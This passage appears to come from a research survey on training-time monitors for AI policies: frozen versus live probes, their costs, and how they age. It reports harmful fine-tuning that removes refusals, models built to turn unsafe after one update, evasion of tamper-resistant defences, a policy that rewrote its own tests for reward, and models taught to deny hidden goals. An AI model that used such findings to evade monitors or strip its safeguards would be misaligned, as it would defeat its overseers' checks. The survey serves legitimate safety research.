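| Network B | 10 and 0.1 | 1 | 10.01 and 1.1 | 11.011 |

Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight. Network B's first weight is large, so its small second weight receives a large update, which the first weight then multiplies.

The proof uses the same idea with matrices. Let two neighbouring linear layers compute $M = W_2W_1$. Replacing $W_1$ with $AW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2A^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $A$, leaves $M$ unchanged. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $M$, one step of size $\alpha$ gives

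$$M_+ = M - \alpha\left(G\,W_1^{\top}A^{\top}A\,W_1 + W_2(A^{\top}A)^{-1}W_2^{\top}G\right) + \alpha^2\,G M^{\top}G.$$

The function depends on $A$ only after the update. If $A$ only swaps coordinates, then $A^{\top}A = I$ and the updated function doesn't change, so $A$ must also stretch the layers. Bakman and colleagues show that someone can choose $A$ so that one training step on a given set of harmless data produces a chosen forbidden answer.

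The theorem covers any non-empty set of forbidden input-output pairs and any non-empty set of training data, under mild technical conditions. A model that avoids every forbidden pair now may produce one after a single update, and even unlimited queries cannot rule this out. Bakman and colleagues show that one update can bring out as many as $h - 1$ forbidden pairs in a network with a hidden layer of width $h$, so a wider network can hide more of them.

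They also built language models with this weakness by deliberately training them to fail after an update. Their version of Llama-3.2-3B had a safety score of 0.954 on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, where 1 means that every answer was safe. After one step on 32 ordinary instruction examples, its score fell to 0.085, while the normal Llama model's score fell only from 0.975 to 0.973. The size of the drop depended on the data, since the weakened model still scored 0.923 after one step on mathematics problems.

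A frozen reader that scores the policy's text is a black-box test of the policy, so the theorem applies to it. It cannot certify the next checkpoint, no matter how many answers it approves at the current one. A provider should therefore run the monitor again after every customer's fine-tuning, before releasing the new model.

The theorem does not imply that the monitor will miss the bad answers once the model starts giving them, and Bakman and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training produces such fragile models. Reading the policy's own activations is not guaranteed to solve the problem either. A probe for harmfulness could detect that network B's hidden number is ten times network A's, but nothing about the larger number would indicate harm. Bakman and colleagues conclude that certification has to examine the weights, the update rule or the behaviour after an update. A provider can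 examine all three, but a developer who releases the weights cannot know what updates other people will make.

### Freezing the weights that matter for safety

A provider might try to stop fine-tuning from undoing safe behaviour by freezing the weights that produce it and letting the customer's data change the rest. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They estimated how much each weight in Llama2-7B-chat mattered for refusing harmful requests by multiplying the weight by its gradient on examples of refusals. This approximates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero.

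They then froze the highest-ranked weights and fine-tuned the others on ordinary instructions. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the model no longer refused.

| Weights frozen | After 10 examples | After 50 examples | After 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing helped noticeably only in the run with ten examples. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning created new pathways around the frozen weights, as adapters can also do.

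More recent results are better but mixed. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, fine-tuned a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B on an unrelated task and measured the average success rate of direct harmful requests and three jailbreak methods. The average was 54% with no weights frozen, 34% with 10% frozen and 18% with half frozen. When they changed the coordinates of the weight space first, freezing 10% lowered the average to 15%.

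Whether freezing part of a model protects a behavior can depend on the coordinates we use to describe the weights. Suppose a refusal depends on the output $w_1 + w_2$, with $w_1 = 3$ and $w_2 = 1$. If we freeze $w_1$, training can still reduce the output from 4 to 2 by lowering $w_2$ to −1. If we instead describe the weights by their sum and their difference and freeze the sum, the output stays at 4 however training changes the difference.

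Kim and colleagues find suitable coordinates from the activations that enter each layer when the model processes harmful requests paired with refusals. With these activations as the columns of $H$, they compute

$$HH^{\top} = U\Sigma U^{\top}, \qquad \widetilde W = WU,$$

and freeze the entries of $\widetilde W$ with the largest gradients on the refusal data. The protection is only partial because training the earlier layers can still change what enters this one.

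The change of coordinates may also matter less than the first comparison suggests. In a second test, on Llama-2-7B-Chat, attacks succeeded 20.8% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, 9.2% with important weights frozen in the original coordinates, and 6.9% with them frozen in the new coordinates, so most of the improvement came from freezing. But SN-Tune, an older method that also protects safety-related neurons, did much worse than unrestricted fine-tuning on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with attacks succeeding 54% of the time compared with 9%.

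All of these methods work only if whoever runs the training cooperates, so they suit a fine-tuning service but don't protect against someone who has the weights. They are also meant to protect the policy's refusals rather than a probe.

### Where tamper-resistant training stands

Tamper-resistant training is meant to modify the weights before release so that harmful fine-tuning is slow or expensive. Developers of these methods often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attacked the same kinds of defence, the best resisted only several hundred steps. They add that even thousands of steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

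Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open models, five of them with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. For each model and attack, they searched over 40 training configurations and kept the most harmful version that lost no more than 10% of the original model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Every model reached a harmfulness of more than 0.74, on a scale from 0 to 1, under at least one attack.

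TAR, which simulates attacks during training, reduced the worst result for Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12. But before any attack, the TAR model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

Some defences worked against weaker attacks. When fine-tuning was limited to 64 steps and harmful examples to 2% of the data, a tuned version of a defence called Booster cut harmfulness on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but it was ineffective against the full attack. A fine-tuning service could impose similar limits by screening the data and capping the length of training, so these defences may be more useful there than in open models.

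PATCHER, introduced in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), simulates longer attacks. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples, records the change in weights $\delta$, and then trains the original weights $\theta$ to give safe answers both with and without that change:

$$L(\theta) = \alpha\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta + \delta) + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta).$$

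Reusing each $\delta$ for many updates reduces the computation needed. The experiments tested the defence on Qwen2.5-1.5B against attacks of 2,000 fine-tuning steps. When the attack data came from the same collection as the simulated attacks, the model gave harmful answers to 18% of AdvBench requests, compared with 56% for a model given ordinary safety training. With data from one of the other collections, the figures were 71% and 76%. The defence therefore depended heavily on how well the developer had anticipated the attack.

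The most durable results come from keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents related to biological threats from the pretraining data. The stronger of its filters removed about 8% of the documents. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, and filtering caused no measured loss of unrelated abilities. The models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and no defence the team tried withstood fine-tuning combined with such information.

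Filtering seems less promising for the behaviours that training-time monitors usually target. Casper and colleagues report that it gives durable protection when it removes a whole field of technical knowledge, but not when it targets simpler tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. Cheating and deception are probably closer to those tendencies, since a model needs little specialist knowledge to copy an expected output or tell a lie.

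### Checking that a reader is really frozen

When the developer keeps control of the reader, the remaining danger is often a mistake, such as repeatedly reloading the reader, as happened in Yeung and Ramaswamy's experiment.

Hashing the weights could catch this. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file into a short string, and changing even one weight will almost certainly produce a different string. The developer records the hashes of the reader and the probe before training and checks them whenever the software loads either one. The record should also cover the tokenizer, layer, token position and threshold, because changing any of these can change the score.

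Matching hashes prove only that the files are the same. Zhou and Tao's probe would have passed this check even though it read the wrong token throughout training. Developers can also score a fixed set of good and bad texts at intervals, using the same software as the training run. A frozen reader should return the same scores each time, apart from small rounding differences, and separate the good texts from the bad. Chen and Pan did something similar with their matched pairs of images.

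Running the reader as a separate process also prevents the training job from updating it by accident. The job sends the reader finished text and receives a number, so no gradient can pass back through the score and the optimizer cannot access the reader's weights. A bug in the training job could still drop the score or reverse its sign.

The scoring code also needs protection from the policy when the policy can run programs. If those programs can modify the monitor's code, the policy might learn to rewrite it, as Wong and colleagues' policy did with its tests. Developers can keep the scoring code and its logs on a machine that those programs cannot write to, and require separate permission to change them. Requiring permission would also make it harder to accidentally add a reserved probe to the reward.

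Other software routinely uses hashes and separate processes, but this doesn't show that AI companies use them for training-time monitors. The published experiments did use frozen copies to score a policy's text, as well as repeated tests on fixed examples.

Stronger guarantees are still proposals. Casper and colleagues describe proofs of training, cryptographic records with which a developer could show that a model went through a specified process. These might let an outsider verify that a particular monitor supplied the reward. They also discuss hardware locking, which would let a model run only on approved secure hardware but may be impractical because it needs specialized equipment. A developer could instead keep some of the model's layers on its own server, so that users never hold all the weights. But attackers can already reconstruct small hidden portions, and researchers do not yet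 know how much of a large model a developer would have to withhold.

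## What a frozen reader costs

A developer who freezes the reader has to run a second network, which takes computing power and memory. The monitor may also be less accurate, because the reader lacks whatever training has added to the policy. Freezing limits what the policy can learn only if the developer freezes part of the policy itself instead of a copy.

### Computation and memory

A network with $N$ weights needs about $2N$ operations to process one token, because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. Training on that token takes about $6N$ operations, because the backward pass, which computes the gradients, needs about twice as many as the forward pass. Both estimates leave out smaller amounts of computation, such as comparing each token with the earlier ones.

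Suppose a policy with 12 billion weights writes answers of 1,000 tokens. Writing one answer takes about 24 trillion operations, and training all the weights on it takes 72 trillion. A live reader adds almost no computation, because the policy computes the activations anyway. A frozen copy has to process the whole answer again, which takes another 24 trillion operations.

LoRA saves about $2N$ of the $6N$ training computation because the optimizer needs no gradients for the frozen weights. *LoRA Without Regret*, Hugging Face's guide to reproducing experiments by the company Thinking Machines, likewise reports that LoRA takes about 67% of the computation of full fine-tuning.

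| Training method (trillions of operations per answer) | Writing | Training | Frozen reader | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, live reader | 24 | 72 | – | 96 |
| All weights, frozen reader | 24 | 72 | 24 | 120 |
| LoRA, live reader | 24 | 48 | – | 72 |
| LoRA, frozen reader | 24 | 48 | 24 | 96 |

In this example, switching to LoRA saves exactly as much computation as the frozen reader adds. The reader can also stop at the probe's layer, so a probe halfway up the network needs only 12 trillion operations. The reader can process all the finished answer's tokens in parallel, while the policy had to generate them one at a time, so the delay is usually smaller than the operation count suggests.

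At 16 bits per weight, a second copy of the network takes 24 GB of memory. That is small compared with full fine-tuning, where the weights, gradients and optimizer's records often take about 16 bytes per weight, or 192 GB here. With LoRA, a second copy would nearly double the memory needed for weights, but the developer can avoid the copy by switching the adapter off. *A Shared Learning Rate Is Not a Neutral Control* (2026) used this method to score a policy's text with its starting weights. The reader still needs its own pass over the text, even without a second copy.

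If training includes a KL penalty, the monitor may not need an extra pass through the frozen copy. To compute the penalty, the trainer already runs a reference model over every answer. If that model is the frozen copy, the probe can read its activations during the same pass. A linear probe on a vector of 4,000 numbers needs about 8,000 operations per token, compared with 24 billion for the network.

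The KL penalty and the reader can share a forward pass only if they need the same weights and the same text. RLFR could not have shared one for most of its run, because the team periodically replaced the reference model but kept the same reader. Some developers leave out the KL penalty to save time, and a frozen reader would add that time back. The reader takes even more memory if it is larger than the policy. In the Countdown experiment, Fel and colleagues scored a 9-billion-parameter policy with a 35-billion-parameter reader, whose weights take about 70 GB at 16 bits, compared with 18 GB for a copy of the policy.

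A live reader can take more compute than a frozen one if its probe needs frequent refitting. Suppose each training step uses 256 answers of 1,000 tokens. A frozen 12-billion-parameter reader needs about 6 quadrillion operations to score them. Refitting a live probe on 1,500 labelled answers of 250 tokens takes about 9 quadrillion, because the current policy has to process all of them again. A frozen reader's activations on those labelled answers never change, so the developer can compute them once and store them.

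The extra computation for a frozen copy is harder to justify after training. Answering users' requests involves no backward pass, so running the whole copy as well nearly doubles the computation per answer. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) explain in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that probes add little computation because they read activations the deployed model has already computed. A probe on a separate copy loses most of that advantage.

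### What the policy's own activations add

Probes can outperform monitors that read only text, but this alone does not show that probes need the policy's current activations. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts labelled by whether the model knowingly said something false. They tested the probes on agents given a normal task and, in some runs, a hidden one as well. After each action, they added a question about whether the agent had done anything the user had not asked for, and compared the probe's score when the answer was "yes" with its score when it was "no".

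On SHADE-Arena, a set of such tasks, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor that did not see the agent's reasoning. The difference was larger when each monitor could flag only 1% of innocent steps. At that threshold, one probe on Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than Kimi K3, a large language model used as a text monitor.

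A frozen copy might have done just as well, since it could have read the same transcripts. Other models had written nearly all the text used to train the probes, so a reader evidently doesn't need to have written a text to detect a falsehood in it. The experiment shows that reading activations is useful, but it did not compare current activations with those of an earlier copy.

Another experiment by Hollinsworth and colleagues comes much closer to isolating what a frozen copy would miss. They used versions of Qwen3.6-27B with adapters that gave each one a hidden goal and taught it to deny having that goal. Two versions denied the same goal, but only one had it and was lying. With the reasoning removed, a probe on each model's own activations distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. The original model, without adapters, would compute the same activations for identical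 denials, so no probe on it could tell them apart.

The AUROC varied with the goal. It was above 0.90 for five of the eight models tested but only 0.63 for one trained to underperform at mathematics. The researchers suspect that this model did not represent itself as having the goal when asked.

The researchers also detected the lies without reading the policy's activations. They asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. Across the eight models, the median AUROC was 0.913 with this method and 0.908 with the probe. This method still requires the current policy, and using those probabilities in the reward would create an incentive to change them. A developer could instead log them and use a frozen reader for the reward.

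A frozen copy should lose less when the relevant knowledge predates training. In another test, Hollinsworth and colleagues selected questions that a model answered the same way in all ten tries, then used a hint to push it towards a different answer. On all but the smallest models, the best probes were good at detecting answers that contradicted the model's original ones. A frozen copy would have the same original knowledge, so it could probably detect many of these contradictions too, though the researchers did not test this.

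In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a question whether a particular model would answer it correctly. Some probes read that model's own activations, and others read another model's. On full test sets, the probes that read another model usually did as well as those that read the model itself, partly because the models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions.

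Among questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics. A frozen copy shares the policy's original training, so it should be a better substitute than the unrelated models in this test.

When the text alone can settle a question, a better reader may be more useful than the policy's own activations. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave a model with 0.6 billion parameters 1,200 logical conclusions to check, half of them false. The model answered "yes" every time, although a probe on its activations separated true from false with an AUROC of 0.964. A probe on a larger model from another family reached 0.990 on the same problems.

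Most of the information was also present in the small model's output probabilities. Ranking the conclusions by how strongly the model favoured "yes" over "no" gave an AUROC of 0.887, so the probe added about 0.076. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe added only 0.008. Developers therefore have little reason to insist on reading the policy's current activations when they want to know whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but they have a much stronger reason when they want to know whether training has given the policy a hidden goal.

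### Small probes and retrained monitors

A small probe can use only the features the reader already represents, whereas a retrained monitor can learn new ones for its task. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic measured this difference in 2025 in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They trained several monitors on about 70,000 prompts to detect requests for help with biological weapons. The compute figures below for these monitors are illustrative, because Anthropic does not publish the sizes of its models.

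| Monitor | Extra computation, as a share of the policy's | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the average activation | 0.1% | Below the smallest separate classifier |
| Linear probe with a moving average of token scores | 0.1% | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Linear probe after an added question | 3% | About the same as the moving-average probe |
| Policy's network with a retrained final layer | 4.25% | About equal to a separate classifier costing 25% |

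Retraining only the final layer recovered most of the accuracy that the linear probes lacked. Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers did not clearly improve accuracy further, and all these versions remained slightly less accurate than a fully retrained model of the same size.

A frozen reader can get the same improvement if the developer retrains the copy's final layer, or the whole copy, and freezes it before the policy's training starts. The principle requires only that the policy's optimizer cannot change the reader. The retrained layers could no longer also serve as part of the KL reference, but any unchanged layers below them still could.

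These comparisons may be too favourable to probes as training-time monitors. The classifiers read users' prompts, not the policy's answers, and the test attacks targeted other systems. A policy in training adapts to the monitor that scores it, so the monitors that use less compute might be easier to exploit than their accuracy suggests.

At Google, Kramár and colleagues found that the way a probe combines its readings can matter as much as the features it reads. They trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Existing designs worked on short prompts but failed on long ones, where a small harmful passage can disappear in an average. Suppose 10 tokens of a 1,000-token text score 5 and the other 990 score −1. The average is −0.94, which looks harmless, while the maximum is 5. One of their new designs, MultiMax, therefore takes the highest reading from each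 of several detectors and adds them:

$$s = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max_j\, v_k^{\top} y_j.$$

Here $y_j$ is the activation at token $j$ after a small network has transformed it, and $v_k$ is what detector $k$ looks for. The best probes of this kind were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro prompted to classify the same requests, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. The features were good enough once the probe could find the relevant part of a long text. Wong and colleagues' early probes also had trouble finding the relevant part when the policy's answers grew longer.

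Combining a probe with a language model gave a lower error rate than either alone, although the error bars were wide. The probe classified the clear cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash handled the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total. A training-time monitor could use an outside grader in the same way. At the prices Prasad and colleagues estimated for the first 300 steps of RLFR, sending 8% of the grading to Gemini with web search would have cost about $27,500, compared with about $344,000 for all of it.

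None of the new designs greatly reduced the success of attacks aimed at the probe itself. A probe that is highly accurate before training may also still not give a useful reward, as in Yeung and Ramaswamy's experiment. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) used probes on a frozen reference model to train another model to write practice tasks. It found that accuracy and calibration were not enough to predict which probes would lead to successful training.

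### How a frozen reader ages

A frozen reader stays the same during training, while the policy may learn to do things the reader cannot interpret. This may matter little in short training runs. *EDIT* (2026) trained a model to grade exam answers and used a frozen copy to estimate, at each step of the reasoning, which mark the grader was likely to give. After reinforcement learning, the average KL divergence between the frozen copy's estimates and the trained policy's own was only 0.026 on 200 biology answers, and it was about the same early and late in the reasoning.

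This supports using the old reader for that run, but it mainly shows that the policy had changed little. A reader is more likely to become outdated if the policy learns to solve problems that its earlier version could not.

In an experiment by Villuri and colleagues, a probe did little better than chance when the reader could not solve the problem. They described an ant's moves on a grid and asked a model to check a proposed final position. Each wrong position was the correct endpoint of another path, so it could not be identified from the position alone. A probe on the model's activations had an AUROC of 0.70 on short paths, which the model could partly follow, and 0.58 on longer ones. If reinforcement learning taught a policy to follow the longer paths, a probe on a frozen copy would probably still be unable to judge the policy's answers. The task would be easier if the policy wrote down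 the position after every move, because the copy could then check one move at a time.

A much weaker reader can also miss what a stronger model is about to do. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used probes to predict which prompts would make a 70-billion-parameter model's response go off course. A probe on that model's own activations had a balanced accuracy of 0.866, compared with 0.72 for a probe on a 1-billion-parameter model reading the same prompts. Part of the gap may reflect how much detail each model extracts from the prompt, and a policy rarely becomes this much more capable than its own starting point in one training run.

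Hollinsworth and colleagues likewise found that probes did far worse on the smallest model in each family they tested. This suggests that a developer should start with a capable reader if the run will be long. However, each model served as both agent and reader, so the result does not show how well an old reader would monitor a stronger policy.

Replacing the frozen copy with a newer version of the policy gives the monitor a reader that can represent what the policy has learned, but that reader also contains every other change training has made to the activations. The original probe may no longer fit them. Even if it still ranks examples correctly, its threshold may no longer work, as Shire and Kim found.

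Refreshing the copy also makes earlier and later scores harder to compare. An answer's score stays the same between refreshes but may change at each one, so a drop in the average score after a refresh could come from better answers or from the new copy. Developers can tell these apart by scoring the same stored answers with both the old and new copies at each refresh. They can also refit the probe on labelled examples before using the new copy for rewards.

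The more often a developer refreshes a frozen reader, the more it behaves like a live one. If the developer replaces the copy after every update, it is a live reader with a detached score. Replacing it every few hundred updates keeps scores stable between replacements, but changes in the activations can still build up from one copy to the next.

Updating the probe without changing the reader may be enough. If the policy starts writing a new kind of bad answer, the developer can label some examples, run them through the old reader and refit the probe. This works only if the old reader's activations still distinguish good answers from bad ones. If the refitted probe also fails, the reader is probably too old.

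### What freezing costs the policy

Reading a separate frozen copy doesn't directly limit what the policy can learn, because the optimizer can still change all of the policy's weights. A poor reward can still damage the policy, for example by training it to refuse safe requests, but that damage comes from the behaviour being rewarded.

The limit applies if a developer freezes the policy's own layers up to the probe. This avoids a second pass and keeps the probe's readings fixed, but training can then change only the layers above. In Fel and colleagues' bird experiments, a classifier with a frozen vision encoder came close to one trained on balanced data. Telling waterbirds from landbirds needed only a new readout of features that the encoder already computed. A language model learning a new skill may need to change its lower layers too.

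The sycophancy experiment by Fel and colleagues gives some reason for concern. They trained OLMo 3 7B with the reliance penalty applied at layer 17, then copied some of its layers into the model trained without the penalty. Copying five consecutive layers ending at or just after layer 17 recovered about three quarters of the reduction in sycophancy, while copying any single layer further up recovered none. Benchmark scores stayed within 0.6 points.

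If the developer had frozen everything up to layer 17, training could not have made the change there. It might have found another solution higher up, since a penalty applied at layer 17 pushes the layers just below it to change when they are trainable. The experiment doesn't establish how much freezing the lower half would reduce performance, and neither do the published comparisons of LoRA, because they place adapters throughout the network.

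Those comparisons do show whether a developer can use LoRA to get a low-overhead frozen reader without weakening the policy. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) compared LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using the best learning rate for each. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even rank-1 adapters matched the performance of full fine-tuning.

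The researchers explain this by how little information each reward contains. A reward that only marks an answer right or wrong provides at most one bit. Their run on one mathematics dataset used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, so the policy had at most about 320,000 bits to learn from. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million weights, which is more than enough to store that much information. A probe's score can contain more than one bit, but still far less information than the thousands of tokens in a supervised example.

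LoRA did fall behind in some supervised training. It learned less efficiently when the dataset was too large for the adapter's capacity, and in some tests its performance dropped more than full fine-tuning's as the batch size grew. Thinking Machines also found that adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse than adapters on the feed-forward layers, even with about the same number of trainable weights (0.25 billion against 0.24 billion). A developer who restricts where adapters go to protect a probe could therefore lose performance that a higher rank would not restore.

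Later work qualifies the finding that the smallest adapters are enough. According to a third-party summary, *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* compared more than twelve adapter methods in reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. It found that several variants consistently beat standard LoRA, while adapters below a certain capacity fell short. Some methods that start the adapter from the main components of the original weights failed badly. If such a method subtracts those components from the frozen matrix, switching the adapter off no longer restores the original model for use as the frozen reader.

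LoRA and full fine-tuning can also change a model differently even when they perform equally well on the training task. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* found that LoRA adds strong new directions, called intruder dimensions, to the weight matrices, while full fine-tuning does not. Models trained with LoRA forgot less overall, but intruder dimensions caused much of the forgetting that did occur. According to the paper, they are likely to accumulate over several rounds of fine-tuning. A developer adds a round each time they refresh the frozen reader by merging the adapter into the base and starting a new one, so frequent refreshes could make the policy lose some of its earlier abilities and make the reader less stable.
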